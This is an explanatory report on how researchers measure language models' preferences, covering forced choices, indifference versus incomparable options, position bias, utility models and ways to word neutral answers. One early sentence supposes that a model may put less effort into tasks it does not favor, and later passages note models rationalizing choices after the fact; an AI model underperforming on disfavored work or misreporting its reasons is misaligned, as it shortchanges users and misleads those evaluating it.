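# Letting language models express indifference, decline to choose or disclaim preferences

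## What a language model can mean by having no preference

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often behave as if they liked some things better than others, and researchers have begun to measure this. They usually use a forced choice, in which they show a model two options, accept only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeat this over many pairs. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to care about the results. A model may put less effort into tasks it does not favor, its preferences may clash with those of its users, and those preferences may bear on whether an AI system has a welfare of its own. But a forced choice doesn't let the model answer that it has no preference.

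Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two questions, most of them from the website Quora, and then answer the one they had picked. A pair in that style might offer (A) explaining to a beginner how vaccines work, or (B) advising someone whose partner has stopped talking to them. Suppose the instructions did not insist on a letter. A model could then avoid choosing in at least five ways:

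- "They are equal." Taken at face value, this is a definite judgment. The model has compared the two tasks and rates them equally good, so a small improvement to either one should settle the choice.
- "It depends." The question leaves out something that the ranking turns on, such as how long the answer has to be. Once somebody supplies the missing detail, the model should be able to choose.
- "I cannot tell." This is a remark about knowledge. The model may well rank one task above the other without being able to report which.
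- "I would rather not say." The model withholds its answer. It may have a strong preference, a weak one or none.
- "As an AI I have no preferences." This is a disclaimer, and it covers every pair of options, not only this one. If it is literally true, then "they are equal" is false, because rating two things equally good is already a way of ranking them.

All five replies decline in the broad sense that the model does not make the requested choice. A neutral option is any added answer that picks neither task. If a researcher adds only one, worded "no preference", it may cover all five replies, and the researcher will be unable to separate them afterwards.

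### Ties and gaps

The terms for distinguishing these replies come from economics and philosophy. A preference relation compares items using the phrase "at least as good as", which textbooks write as ≽. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines the other terms from this relation. An agent strictly prefers x to y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold.

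An agent's preferences are complete if, for every pair of items x and y, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. They are transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. If neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds, the two items are incomparable for that agent, and its preferences are incomplete. An agent that is indifferent between x and y can still have complete preferences, because both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold.

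An indifferent agent and one with a gap in its preferences can look the same from outside, since neither ranks one option above the other. Slightly improving one option distinguishes them. Suppose a model ranks neither the vaccine question nor the relationship question above the other, but prefers a version of the vaccine question with the spelling corrected to the original. (Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions.) If the two original tasks were equally good, the model should prefer the corrected vaccine question to the relationship question. If it still ranks neither above the other, the original tasks were incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, versions of it for preferences go back to the 1950s.

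Standard utility theory has no room for such gaps, because it gives every option a single number and any two numbers can be compared. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a parallel theory that drops the completeness assumption. He doubted completeness more than any of the other axioms, even for ideally rational agents, who might face a choice too hypothetical or too complicated to answer honestly. In his theory, if the agent prefers x to y, x gets the higher number, but a higher number does not prove a preference as it would in the standard theory. Aumann reported in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction* (1964) that one of the theorems was false as stated and needed stronger conditions.

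Later work replaced the single number with several. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, where x is at least as good as y only if every function scores x at least as high as y. For example, one function might measure how useful an answer would be and another how safe it would be. If the vaccine question scores 5 for usefulness and 2 for safety, and the relationship question scores 2 and 5, the functions rank the tasks differently, so the tasks are incomparable. Raising the vaccine question's scores to 5.1 and 2.1 makes it better than before on both measures, but it still scores lower than the relationship question on safety, so the tasks remain incomparable. An agent with these preferences violates only the completeness axiom.

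The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete preferences that further knowledge or reflection would resolve in exactly one way, those that could resolve in several ways, and those that nothing resolves. "I cannot tell" suggests the first kind, a hidden ranking that more thought would uncover. "It depends" is closer to the second, with one outcome for each way of filling in the details. None of the five replies quite fits the third, so a researcher who wants to detect incomparability has to write an answer for it.

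### What a forced choice cannot show

A researcher who accepts only A or B assumes completeness, so cannot test it. The researcher records every answer as a ranking, whatever produced it. Collecting more choices does not make completeness testable. A common method in economics counts x as at least as good as y if the agent ever picks x from a set that also contains y. If the agent has to pick something from every possible set, the resulting relation is complete by construction.

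In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and reported a completeness score, defined as the probability that the answer is one of the permitted letters. Ten of the models scored above 0.96, and the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.758. Buchanan and Foster state that they are measuring whether a model keeps to the options it is given. This differs from completeness in economics, because an economist would accept "they are equal" as a complete answer, while here it would lower the score.

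In the same experiments, some pairs listed the same portfolio under both letters, so the only correct judgment was a tie, and an unbiased model would have split its answers evenly. Nine of the twelve models instead gave one letter, on average, more than 95% of the probability that went to A or B. This is mostly an order effect, a bias toward one position in the list, and it means that a model can strongly favor one letter even when the options are identical.

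Forced answers are no more reliable as a sign of settled preferences in people than in language models. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count something as a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of context. This definition makes it possible to test whether people's preferences are complete, and they argue that they are not. In one of their examples, 104 people chose directly between two programs for cleaning a polluted beach, and 48% picked a full cleanup at $750,000 a year over a partial one at $250,000. Another 170 people had to name the figure that would make the two programs equally good, and only 12% gave figures that favored the full cleanup. A study that used just one of these procedures would have recorded a preference for every participant without revealing that the results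 depended on the procedure.

Forced-choice studies sometimes leave out a model because it won't choose. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) put yes-or-no questions and A-or-B scenarios to three commercial models. It compared GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.0 Flash but left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stayed neutral, because the study had no category for neutral answers.

### Stated and revealed preferences

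A stated preference is one an agent reports when asked, while a revealed preference is one an observer infers from the agent's choices, an approach the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. Researchers disagree about which of a language model's answers count as revealed preferences. Gu and colleagues asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and treated the answer as a stated preference. They then asked whether a self-driving car about to hit five pedestrians should swerve, and treated that answer as a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues object that the second question is hypothetical too, since nothing happens as a result of the answer. In their own experiments, the model has to carry out the task it picks.

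That stricter usage is more helpful here because all five replies are statements, and a model's choices can contradict any of them. In the experiment with Quora-style questions, the gap between a model's most and least favored types of question typically corresponded to the favored type winning 97% of direct comparisons. A model that showed this pattern and also said it had no preferences would contradict itself, at least if "preference" means the same thing in both cases.

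Choices also need interpretation, because people with opposite preferences can make the same choice. In *Preferences*, Guala gives the example of two men who go to the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he believes the rival he prefers is closed. Similarly, a model might pick the relationship question because it expects the user to want that. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) names this tendency to go along with the user as a possible confound in preference tests.

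### How the answer comes about

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, which the researcher can often set. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling.

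When a model is close to a tie, temperature strongly affects how often it picks each option. Suppose that only "A" and "B" have any real chance, and that the logit of "A" is higher by 0.1. The model answers "A" about 52% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 0.1, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A researcher who asks a hundred times at temperature zero will see what looks like a unanimous preference. Wang and colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster, ran their models at temperature 1.

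The text around the question also affects the answer. Software wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. With models whose weights are public, researchers can also write the first words of the reply themselves. Buchanan and Foster started the reply with "I choose Option", after which a letter is by far the most natural continuation. This makes it easy to measure the balance between A and B, but it gives the model almost no chance to object to the question.

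What a model tends to write depends heavily on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example replies. In preference optimization, people or other models choose between pairs of replies, and developers train the model to produce more replies like the chosen ones. These comparisons are usually forced choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes this practice for generally giving people no way to mark two options as incomparable, and adds that forcing an answer can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

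Post-training can shape both what a model chooses and what it says about its choices. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two preset attitudes to risk, and its later choices matched the targets closely. Developers can also teach a model set phrases about what an AI is, including the disclaimer. Researchers disagree about whether models report their internal states accurately, and *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* notes that alignment training may encourage evasive answers. The face-value readings of the five replies are therefore hypotheses to test.

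### What counts as a preference

Wang and colleagues define preferences as stable dispositions to choose, so as to leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. This report uses their definition and also leaves those questions open. A model prefers x to y if it reliably picks x over y, even when irrelevant details change.

Some philosophers would not call such a disposition a preference, because they hold that preferences are states of mind and that machines and institutions only behave as if they were choosing from a ranking. Guala argues instead that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that quite different mechanisms can produce them. A hiring committee that votes on candidates two at a time can end up preferring Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith because of its voting rule. Economists routinely describe such committees as having preferences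 without supposing that they have minds.

Given this disagreement, the disclaimer "As an AI I have no preferences" could be true if it refers to feelings but false if it describes behavior. A study of choices can test only the claim about behavior, so the question should specify which meaning is intended.

### The order of work

Someone running such a study starts with a forced-choice baseline, with the positions of the options swapped, because the effect of a neutral option is visible only against the results without it. The wording of the options should then distinguish ties, uncertainty and refusals. Control questions, some with an obviously better answer and others with two identical items, show whether the model uses a neutral option where it fits or takes one whenever it is available. The researcher can then report a neutrality rate, the share of questions on which the model takes a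 neutral option. Disclaimers need separate tests, since a model can produce a trained phrase whatever the pair. The scoring rules should be fixed before the data come in. A researcher can drop neutral answers, count them as ties or treat them as gaps, and this choice can change how consistent a model appears, because even genuine indifference need not be transitive.

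## Starting from a forced choice: how indifference shows when two answers are allowed

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out a forced-choice procedure that later studies have copied and tested. They wrote or collected 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them two at a time to 23 language models. Each prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to respond with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, and in most experiments they sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1. The 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, so they queried only a subset, using an algorithm to pick the pairs likely to be most informative.

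This gives each description in a pair a share, such as 80% for one and 20% for the other. The next step is to turn the shares into a scale.

### Random utility models

A random utility model assumes that the value an agent puts on an outcome varies from one question to the next. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, called Thurstonian, the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking x over y is then

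P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. It turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.84. Software searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed shares, and the researchers then check how well these predict choices that they held back. They read a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences.

The model represents indifference as a probability of 0.5, which two outcomes get when their means are equal. Unequal means can also give a probability close to 0.5 if the variances are large. When the means differ by 0.5, the probability is 0.69 if each variance is 0.5, but 0.54 if each is 12.5. The formula has no term for a gap in the ranking, a missing detail or a refusal.

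Mazeika and colleagues also use these probabilities as a rough measure of completeness. They found that larger models chose more decisively, which they interpret as emerging completeness, and that larger models' preferences formed cycles less often. But an indifferent agent would also score low on this measure, even though its preferences are complete.

Buchanan and Foster show that the step from logits to answers is a random utility model. Adding a particular kind of random noise, scaled by the temperature, to every logit and then choosing the answer with the highest result gives exactly the softmax probabilities. This is true of any model sampled in the ordinary way, so it isn't evidence of stable preferences. The equivalence also applies to the letters "A" and "B", not directly to the options they stand for, so a high logit may come from an order effect rather than the option itself.

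### "Always A" as an expression of indifference

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues discuss models that keep answering "A", or keep answering "B", even when the two descriptions are swapped. This order effect was less common in larger models but remained in the strongest ones they tested. On pairs without a confident favorite, GPT-4o often leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward "B".

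Their main example offers GPT-4o a choice between a car and a sum of money:

| Money offered | Answer when the money is A | Answer when the money is B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | The car both times |
| $3,000 | A | A | Whichever is listed first |
| $10,000 | A | B | The money both times |

GPT-4o's answers changed sensibly with the amount, so they depended on the options. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always A" is a learned strategy for representing indifference when a prompt has no room for a tie. Choosing between the letters at random would be another. They also fitted utility models with and without averaging over the two orders, and the models with averaging predicted held-out choices much better across a wide range of language models. Averaging turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and since treating the pattern as a tie improves the predictions, they argue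 that it probably represents one.

Critics raised a more basic objection in online discussion of the paper. A person who thinks the premise of such a question is flawed may pick a letter only because the instructions demand one, and that answer would have almost no connection to what they would do in a real situation. Language models might do the same. Another participant doubted this because meaningless answers should not produce such consistent preferences. A critic replied that answers could be consistent within this narrow setup without carrying over to others. One of the paper's authors answered that people who are indifferent also have to pick something, and that random utility models correctly capture this as indifference.

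That reply is right about agents who are indifferent, but it doesn't help with an agent who rejects the question, because the utility model would record the same 50–50 split for both. Asking the model to explain its choice of letter may not help either. In the same discussion, an author remarked, based on a few examples, that models tend to rationalize a choice afterwards and that a model with a 50–50 split won't always report being indifferent.

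### Why a better fit does not settle the matter

The car example shows that an order effect on one pair is compatible with clear preferences on others. The claim that "A" represents indifference needs more support, because a plain bias toward the first position would produce the same data.

Suppose that a model's logits favor item x over item y by a utility gap d, and favor whatever is listed first by a position bias b. Writing s(z) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the function that converts a difference in logits into a probability, the model picks x with probability s(d + b) when x comes first and s(d − b) when x comes second. Let the utility gap be 0.5 and the position bias 2:

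- With x first, the model picks x with probability s(2.5) = 0.924.
- With x second, it picks x with probability s(−1.5) = 0.182.
- The average over the two orders is 0.553.
- With no position bias, the probability would be s(0.5) = 0.622.

A utility model with no term for position fits badly because it must fit both 0.924 and 0.182 using the values of the same two items. Averaging removes most of this problem, so the fit improves whether or not the letter represents anything. A better test would compare averaging with a utility model that includes a constant position bias. If that model predicted the held-out choices equally well, there would be no reason to assume that the language model has a strategy for expressing indifference.

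The example also shows that averaging makes a weak preference look closer to a tie than it is, and a larger bias makes this distortion severe. A position bias of 5, together with utility gaps of −10, 0 and 10 for the three sums of money, reproduces every answer in the car example with a probability of at least 99%. Now suppose someone raises the middle offer a little, so that the gap in favor of the money goes from 0 to 2. Without position bias, the model would take the money 88% of the time. With the bias, it still answers "A" at least 95% of the time in each order, and the average probability of taking the money is 0.52.

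Position bias undermines the small-improvement test as a way to detect incomparability. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" at $3,100, a researcher might conclude that it cannot rank the car against the money, when the extra $100 was too little to outweigh the bias.

Buchanan and Foster avoid the distortion by correcting the log odds, the difference between the two letters' logits, before converting to probabilities. They take the log odds of "A" over "B" in the original order, subtract the log odds in the swapped order, and halve the result. In the example above, the log odds are 2.5 and 1.5, so the corrected value is 0.5, which gives the right probability of 0.622. This works if the researcher can read the logits. With ten sampled answers it often fails, because the estimated log odds are infinite if all ten are "A". The researcher can then estimate the position bias as one more parameter of the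 utility model, using all the pairs together.

### Evidence on position bias

Buchanan and Foster had seven open-weight models choose between two portfolios and measured how often position decided the choice. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, position decided none of 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14% when the choice involved a trade-off, and 42% when the two portfolios had equal fitted utility. So "always A" is most common near a tie, as Mazeika and colleagues would expect. But a constant bias toward one position would also produce this pattern, since it can change the answer only when the utility gap is small.

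If the letter expresses indifference, the pull toward it should fade as one option becomes clearly better, while a plain bias should stay about the same size in the logits. The measurements are mixed. Llama 3.1 70B had an average position bias of about 0.56, which varied by only 0.07 between groups of easier and harder pairs, much as a plain bias would. Gemma 2 9B had an average bias of 0.79, which varied by 0.90. This rules out a constant bias for that model, but it would support the indifference reading only if the bias were largest near a tie.

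Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, studied the problem by giving nine models 18 value dilemmas, mostly in Korean, and collecting 20 answers for each order of the options. On one dilemma Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in both orders, so its average across the two orders was exactly 0.50, the same as for a model that weighed the two sides equally. Won and colleagues call this position lock, and they count a dilemma as locked if the most frequent letter is the same in both orders.

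A model that answers at random would still be locked on some dilemmas. In 20 answers, it has a 41.2% probability of a majority for "A", the same for "B", and 17.6% for an even split. The probability of the same majority letter in both orders is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about 6 of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus 4.8 on 11, both clearly more than chance predicts. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which chance could explain.

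Won and colleagues then changed how they accessed the models. When they moved Opus 4.8 from a command-line program to the developer's API, its locked share fell from 61% to 39%, and with reasoning enabled it fell to 22%. DeepSeek's share fell from 100% to 22% once it could reason. On an index where 0 means evenly split choices and 1 means always choosing the same side, DeepSeek moved from 0.06 to 0.63. These changes make it hard to interpret a repeated letter as settled indifference, because DeepSeek would then be indifferent about every dilemma in one setup and lean clearly on many of them in another. Won and colleagues don't treat the later answers as the model's true values, and reasoning could also create a new preference.

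However, reasoning does not reliably correct position bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing, the bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. The bias can also vary between runs, so a researcher can't measure it once and reuse the figure. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports two runs of the same comparison, on the same day, in which GPT-3.5 chose the first item 11% and 49% of the time.

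### Varying one option step by step

The car example has only three amounts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a finer method for choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. It fixes the immediate reward and the delay, then adjusts the later reward by binary search, halving the remaining range for up to 20 steps. The dollar amount at which the model's choice flips is taken as the indifference point. If a model switched from $50 now to a reward in 100 days once that reward reached $75, the implied discount rate would be (75/50 − 1)/100, or 0.005 per day. Some searches find no such point because the model still takes the immediate reward when the later one is 20 times as large.

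Position bias moves the flip point. In the car example, GPT-4o switched to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 when the money came first, and between $3,000 and $10,000 when it came second. Searching in only one order would have put the indifference point too low or too high. Searching in both orders gives two flip points, and if the bias is constant, the indifference point lies between them. The gap between them measures the bias in dollars.

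Buchanan and Foster look for indifference in a model's logits. They start with a portfolio that the model ranks below a reference portfolio, change it gradually into one that the model ranks above it, and check whether the corrected log odds cross zero on the way. With their standard prompt, all twelve models got a perfect score. The crossing marks the point where the options balance, but it can't show that they are equally good, since an agent with incomplete preferences could also have one.

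A clean switch is also less common in other settings. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off at rising intensity. Of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off, 23 showed a statistically significant link between intensity and choice, and only 15 of those had a switching point within the range tested.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues had reported. They took 100 of the original descriptions and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, using the same A/B prompt, ten times in each order at temperature 0. If a model has coherent preferences, its probability of choosing the description should never fall as the description becomes more desirable.

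Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the seven-step curves passed. Scores ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which had no post-training, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini outscored the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered the score of GLM-4.5's hybrid version from 79.5% to 70.7%.

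Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. They acknowledge that their test is strict, because a single dip in the curve counts as a failure, and that models may find some neighboring steps indistinguishable. Temperature 0 makes dips more likely near a tie, since a tiny change in the logits can reverse all ten answers in one order and move the combined result from 1 to 0.5. However, a model that ignored the text and always answered "A" would pass every time, because it would score 0.5 at every step and a flat curve never dips.

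### What a forced-choice baseline can and cannot separate

A researcher who keeps the results for the two orders apart can distinguish three patterns that a single average blurs:

| Pattern across the two orders | Average | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The same item in both | Near 0 or 1 | A preference strong enough to outweigh position bias |
| The same letter in both | About 0.5 | A tie, incomparability, a preference weaker than the position bias, or answers that ignore the content |
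| A mix of letters in each order | About 0.5 | A tie, incomparability, random picking, or conflicting rankings |

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes the last cause in the table, that a model's answers may come from several rankings, each consistent in itself, with one of them deciding each answer. If one ranking gives x a 90% chance of being chosen, another gives it 10%, and each applies half the time, then x wins 50% of the time even though neither ranking treats the items as equal. In the paper's tests on seven models, no single ranking with the same noise for every item could explain the choices, even when the wording and order were held fixed. This does not rule out the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues, which allows more noise for some outcomes than for others.

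Chawla and colleagues also allow for random picks, because models often refuse a hard choice or state that they are choosing at random. With probability α the model flips a fair coin, and otherwise it follows its utilities:

P(x ≻ y) = α/2 + (1 − α) · s(d)

If 60% of picks are random (α = 0.6) and the utility gap is 2, the probability of choosing the preferred option is 0.65, about what a gap of 0.63 would give with no random picks. Distinguishing a weak preference from a strong one diluted by random answers therefore takes many pairs rather than one. Many pairs can reveal the random picks because an α of 0.6 keeps every probability between 0.3 and 0.7, however large the utility gap.

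More forced-choice data will not show whether a model values two options equally, cannot compare them, lacks information or is unwilling to answer. A utility scale can also fit the choices well even if the ranking doesn't matter outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between such rankings and what models do.

The baseline should therefore include, for each model, the share of pairs with the same majority letter in both orders, next to the share expected by chance. It should also count the answers that were not letters. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 74 of Won and colleagues' 720 prompts through the developer's interface. In a similar run, adding a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) reduced refusals from 85 to none. The researchers' first scoring program accepted an "A" or "B" anywhere in a reply, so on one dilemma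 it counted 26 refusals and hedges by Claude Haiku 4.5 as choices, and the result looked like position lock. They now count a reply as a choice only if it begins with one of the two letters.

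## Writing the options for ties, uncertainty and declining

After measuring a forced-choice baseline, a researcher can give the model the same pairs again and allow answers that pick neither item. The new options should cover the replies models tend to give when they aren't forced to choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, collected such replies to the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models this test, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

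Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out. In January 2024 they showed ten models each proposition with its four answers, and counted a reply as valid only if it chose one. Four models, including both versions of GPT-4, gave no valid replies, and a fifth gave one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid replies to 75.8% of the propositions.

They then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, usually with a phrase about being an AI. Of the 100 replies, 63 argued for both sides of the proposition, 22 argued for one side, and 6 refused to answer. Since only 5 replies lacked a disclaimer, at least 17 of the 22 one-sided replies included one.

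Adding pressure to the prompt affected the models differently. When told to pick an option, both GPT-3.5 models gave valid replies at least 80.6% of the time, while the GPT-4 models still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction but stopped when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. These models are long out of date, so the rates are no guide to current ones. Still, the invalid replies were of different kinds, which is a good reason not to give them all one label.

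### One neutral option or several

Here is a prompt with a single neutral option:

> Which task do you prefer?
>
> A. Explain to a beginner how vaccines work.
> B. Advise someone whose partner has stopped talking to them.
> C. No preference.
>
> Answer with one letter.

Answer C mixes ties, uncertainty and disclaimers. A better version gives each meaning its own answer:

> You will do one of these two tasks. Which would you pick? The question is about your choice, not about whether you have feelings. If you pick neither, a coin toss will decide.
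>
> Task 1: Explain to a beginner how vaccines work.
> Task 2: Advise someone whose partner has stopped talking to them.
>
> A. Task 1.
> B. Task 2.
> C. They are equally good. A slight improvement to either would make me pick it.
> D. Neither is better, but they are not equally good. A slight improvement to one would not make me pick it.
> E. It depends on something the descriptions leave out.
> F. One may be better, but I cannot tell which.
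> G. I would rather not answer.
> H. I have no preferences about any tasks.
>
> Answer with one letter.

The wording deliberately avoids some natural phrases. "Cannot decide" would cover both D and F, and "no preference" would cover C, D and H. "Prefer not to answer" uses the word "prefer", which conflicts with a model's claim that it has no preferences. The researcher should toss the coin and carry out the task, so that the prompt is true.

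Each neutral answer also implies something about what the model should do next, which the researcher can test:

| Answer | Follow-up | Expected result if the answer is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| C, equal | Slightly improve one task | The model picks the improved task |
| D, not comparable | Slightly improve one task | The model still ranks neither higher |
| E, depends | Ask for the missing detail and supply it | The model picks a task |
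| F, cannot tell | Allow more reasoning or give more information | The model may settle on a task, and should settle on the same one each time |
| H, no preferences | Offer very unequal tasks | The model still picks neither |

Answer G has no row because it is compatible with any preference.

A model that picked letters at random would take a neutral option a third of the time in the short prompt and three quarters of the time in the long one, so neutrality rates from prompts with different numbers of options aren't comparable. A two-step version avoids this by offering only "Task 1", "Task 2" and "neither", then asking for the reason if the model answers "neither". But because the model gives its reason after choosing, it may be making one up. A reasonable compromise is to use two steps for the main run and the full list for a smaller sample, then check whether the proportions of reasons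 are similar.

Small changes of wording can also change a model's answer. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about the proposition that sex outside marriage is usually immoral. It agreed when they asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Ten such paraphrases produced contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions. Anyone who adds a neutral option should therefore write it in several ways and report the neutrality rate for each.

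### What "no opinion" does in surveys of people

Survey researchers have long debated whether to offer a "no opinion" answer. Without one, some respondents invent an opinion on the spot, and offering the option removes some of these meaningless answers. But it also lets people who have an opinion avoid the effort of working it out. This is called satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough when a careful one would take a lot of thought. Respondents can satisfice by saying "don't know", taking the first option that looks reasonable, or agreeing with whatever statement they are given.

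The explanation only partly applies to models. A model that answers with a single letter does about as much computation for "no preference" as for "Task 1", so abstaining saves no effort. Post-training could still make the neutral answer the more likely one, for instance by rewarding caution on anything that resembles an opinion. The result would look the same, since the model would choose the neutral option even on pairs where it has a stable preference.

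Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models react to changes in a questionnaire as people do. They gave Pew Research Center survey questions to nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families. For 126 questions, they added "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle option. People without a stance then split between the middle option and "don't know", so some people who choose the middle of an ordinary scale don't hold a middle view. In another test, they removed the middle option, which pushes people toward the mild answers on either side.

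No model showed the human pattern on all five effects. All nine also changed their answers in response to typos and scrambled letters, which people tend to ignore. Wording sways people more when they are unsure of their opinion, but the models' uncertainty was not linked to how much the wording swayed them. These models are also old, and Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until they got one of the permitted letters, so the data include no refusals. The human research is useful for choosing what to test, but we can't use it to predict how a given model will react to a "don't know" option.

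### A scale with a midpoint

Unlike a plain choice between two items, a scale shows how strongly a model leans. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) uses five-point scales for policy debates that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power or how the law should treat sex work. Each scale runs from support for one position to support for the other, so a model cannot express support for both, and the only neutral answer is indifference.

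Nikolaev found that models rarely declared neutrality, were often incoherent, and agreed remarkably closely with one another when they took a stance.

On any such scale, an order effect can make a neutral model appear to take a side. Suppose that 1 means full support for the position listed first, 5 means full support for the one listed last, and a neutral model's answers shift one point toward the position listed last. The model answers 4 in both orders. When the second answer is reversed to put both on the same scale, the answers are 4 and 2, which average 3. The model's neutrality rate, or share of midpoint answers, is zero, even though only the order effect moved its answers off the midpoint. A researcher who uses a scale should report both this rate and the average over the two orders, because in this example only the average shows that the model is neutral.

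Researchers may also be tempted to code other responses, such as refusals, as the midpoint. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) avoids this by recording refusals separately from positions on a scale of 0 to 10. On climate change, where 10 is the scientific consensus, Google's Gemma refused to take a position 16% of the time. If a model refuses 16% of the time and otherwise always answers 10, coding its refusals as 5 would lower its average from 10 to 9.2, making it seem to have mild doubts about the science.

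Hedged answers can distort comparisons in a similar way, by making a model look as if its politics differ from those of other models. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) scored what six models wrote about 107 propositions from Swedish politics. On average, GPT's scores were the furthest from the other models', which the study links to GPT's more frequent neutral or hedged answers. But GPT ordered the propositions much as the others did, with an average correlation of 0.773, compared with 0.627 for Grok.

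### Letting the model name every acceptable item

A researcher can let the model choose more than one item instead of adding a box for ties. This produces what economists call a choice correspondence, a record of all the options the agent would choose from each set. Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, tried this with 214 people who chose among four paid tasks, such as adding numbers or checking spelling. They could name as many tasks as they liked, and a random draw then picked one of those. In 54% of all choices, people named at least two tasks.

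People who like several tasks equally lose nothing by naming only one, which can hide their indifference. Bouacida therefore had participants make every choice twice, once with no bonus and once with a bonus of up to one cent that grew with the number of tasks they named. Without the bonus, people may leave out tasks they like equally well, and with it they may add a slightly worse one for the money. The true set of favorites should lie between the two answers. The two answers matched on every set of tasks for 18% of participants.

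A model has no obvious use for a cent, but a researcher could instead ask it to pick one task and list any others that are exactly as good, or to list every task except those that are clearly worse than another on the list. Asking for every "acceptable" task would be a mistake, because two tasks can both be acceptable when one is much better.

A model that names both items of a pair may rate them as equal or find them incomparable. Adding a slightly improved version of one item can show which. Suppose the list contains the vaccine question, the same question with its spelling corrected, and the relationship question. If the model rates the two original tasks as equal and prefers correct spelling, it should name only the corrected vaccine question. If it finds the originals incomparable, it should name both the corrected vaccine question and the relationship question. This works only if the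 model notices the correction and cares about it. Asking it to compare the two spellings directly can check this. Bouacida describes another approach, by the economist Georgios Gerasimou, in which the agent may also name nothing. An empty answer means the agent is putting off the decision, which distinguishes indecision from indifference.

Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) apply the idea to software assistants in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*. Someone who wants to stay dry may be equally happy with an umbrella or a raincoat, but an assistant that must rank everything strictly will always recommend the same one. The researchers ask the model to compare each pair of items in both orders and record one of four results: the first item, the second, indifference, or an invalid answer. Item x counts as at least as good as y if the model picks x or reports indifference in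 either order.

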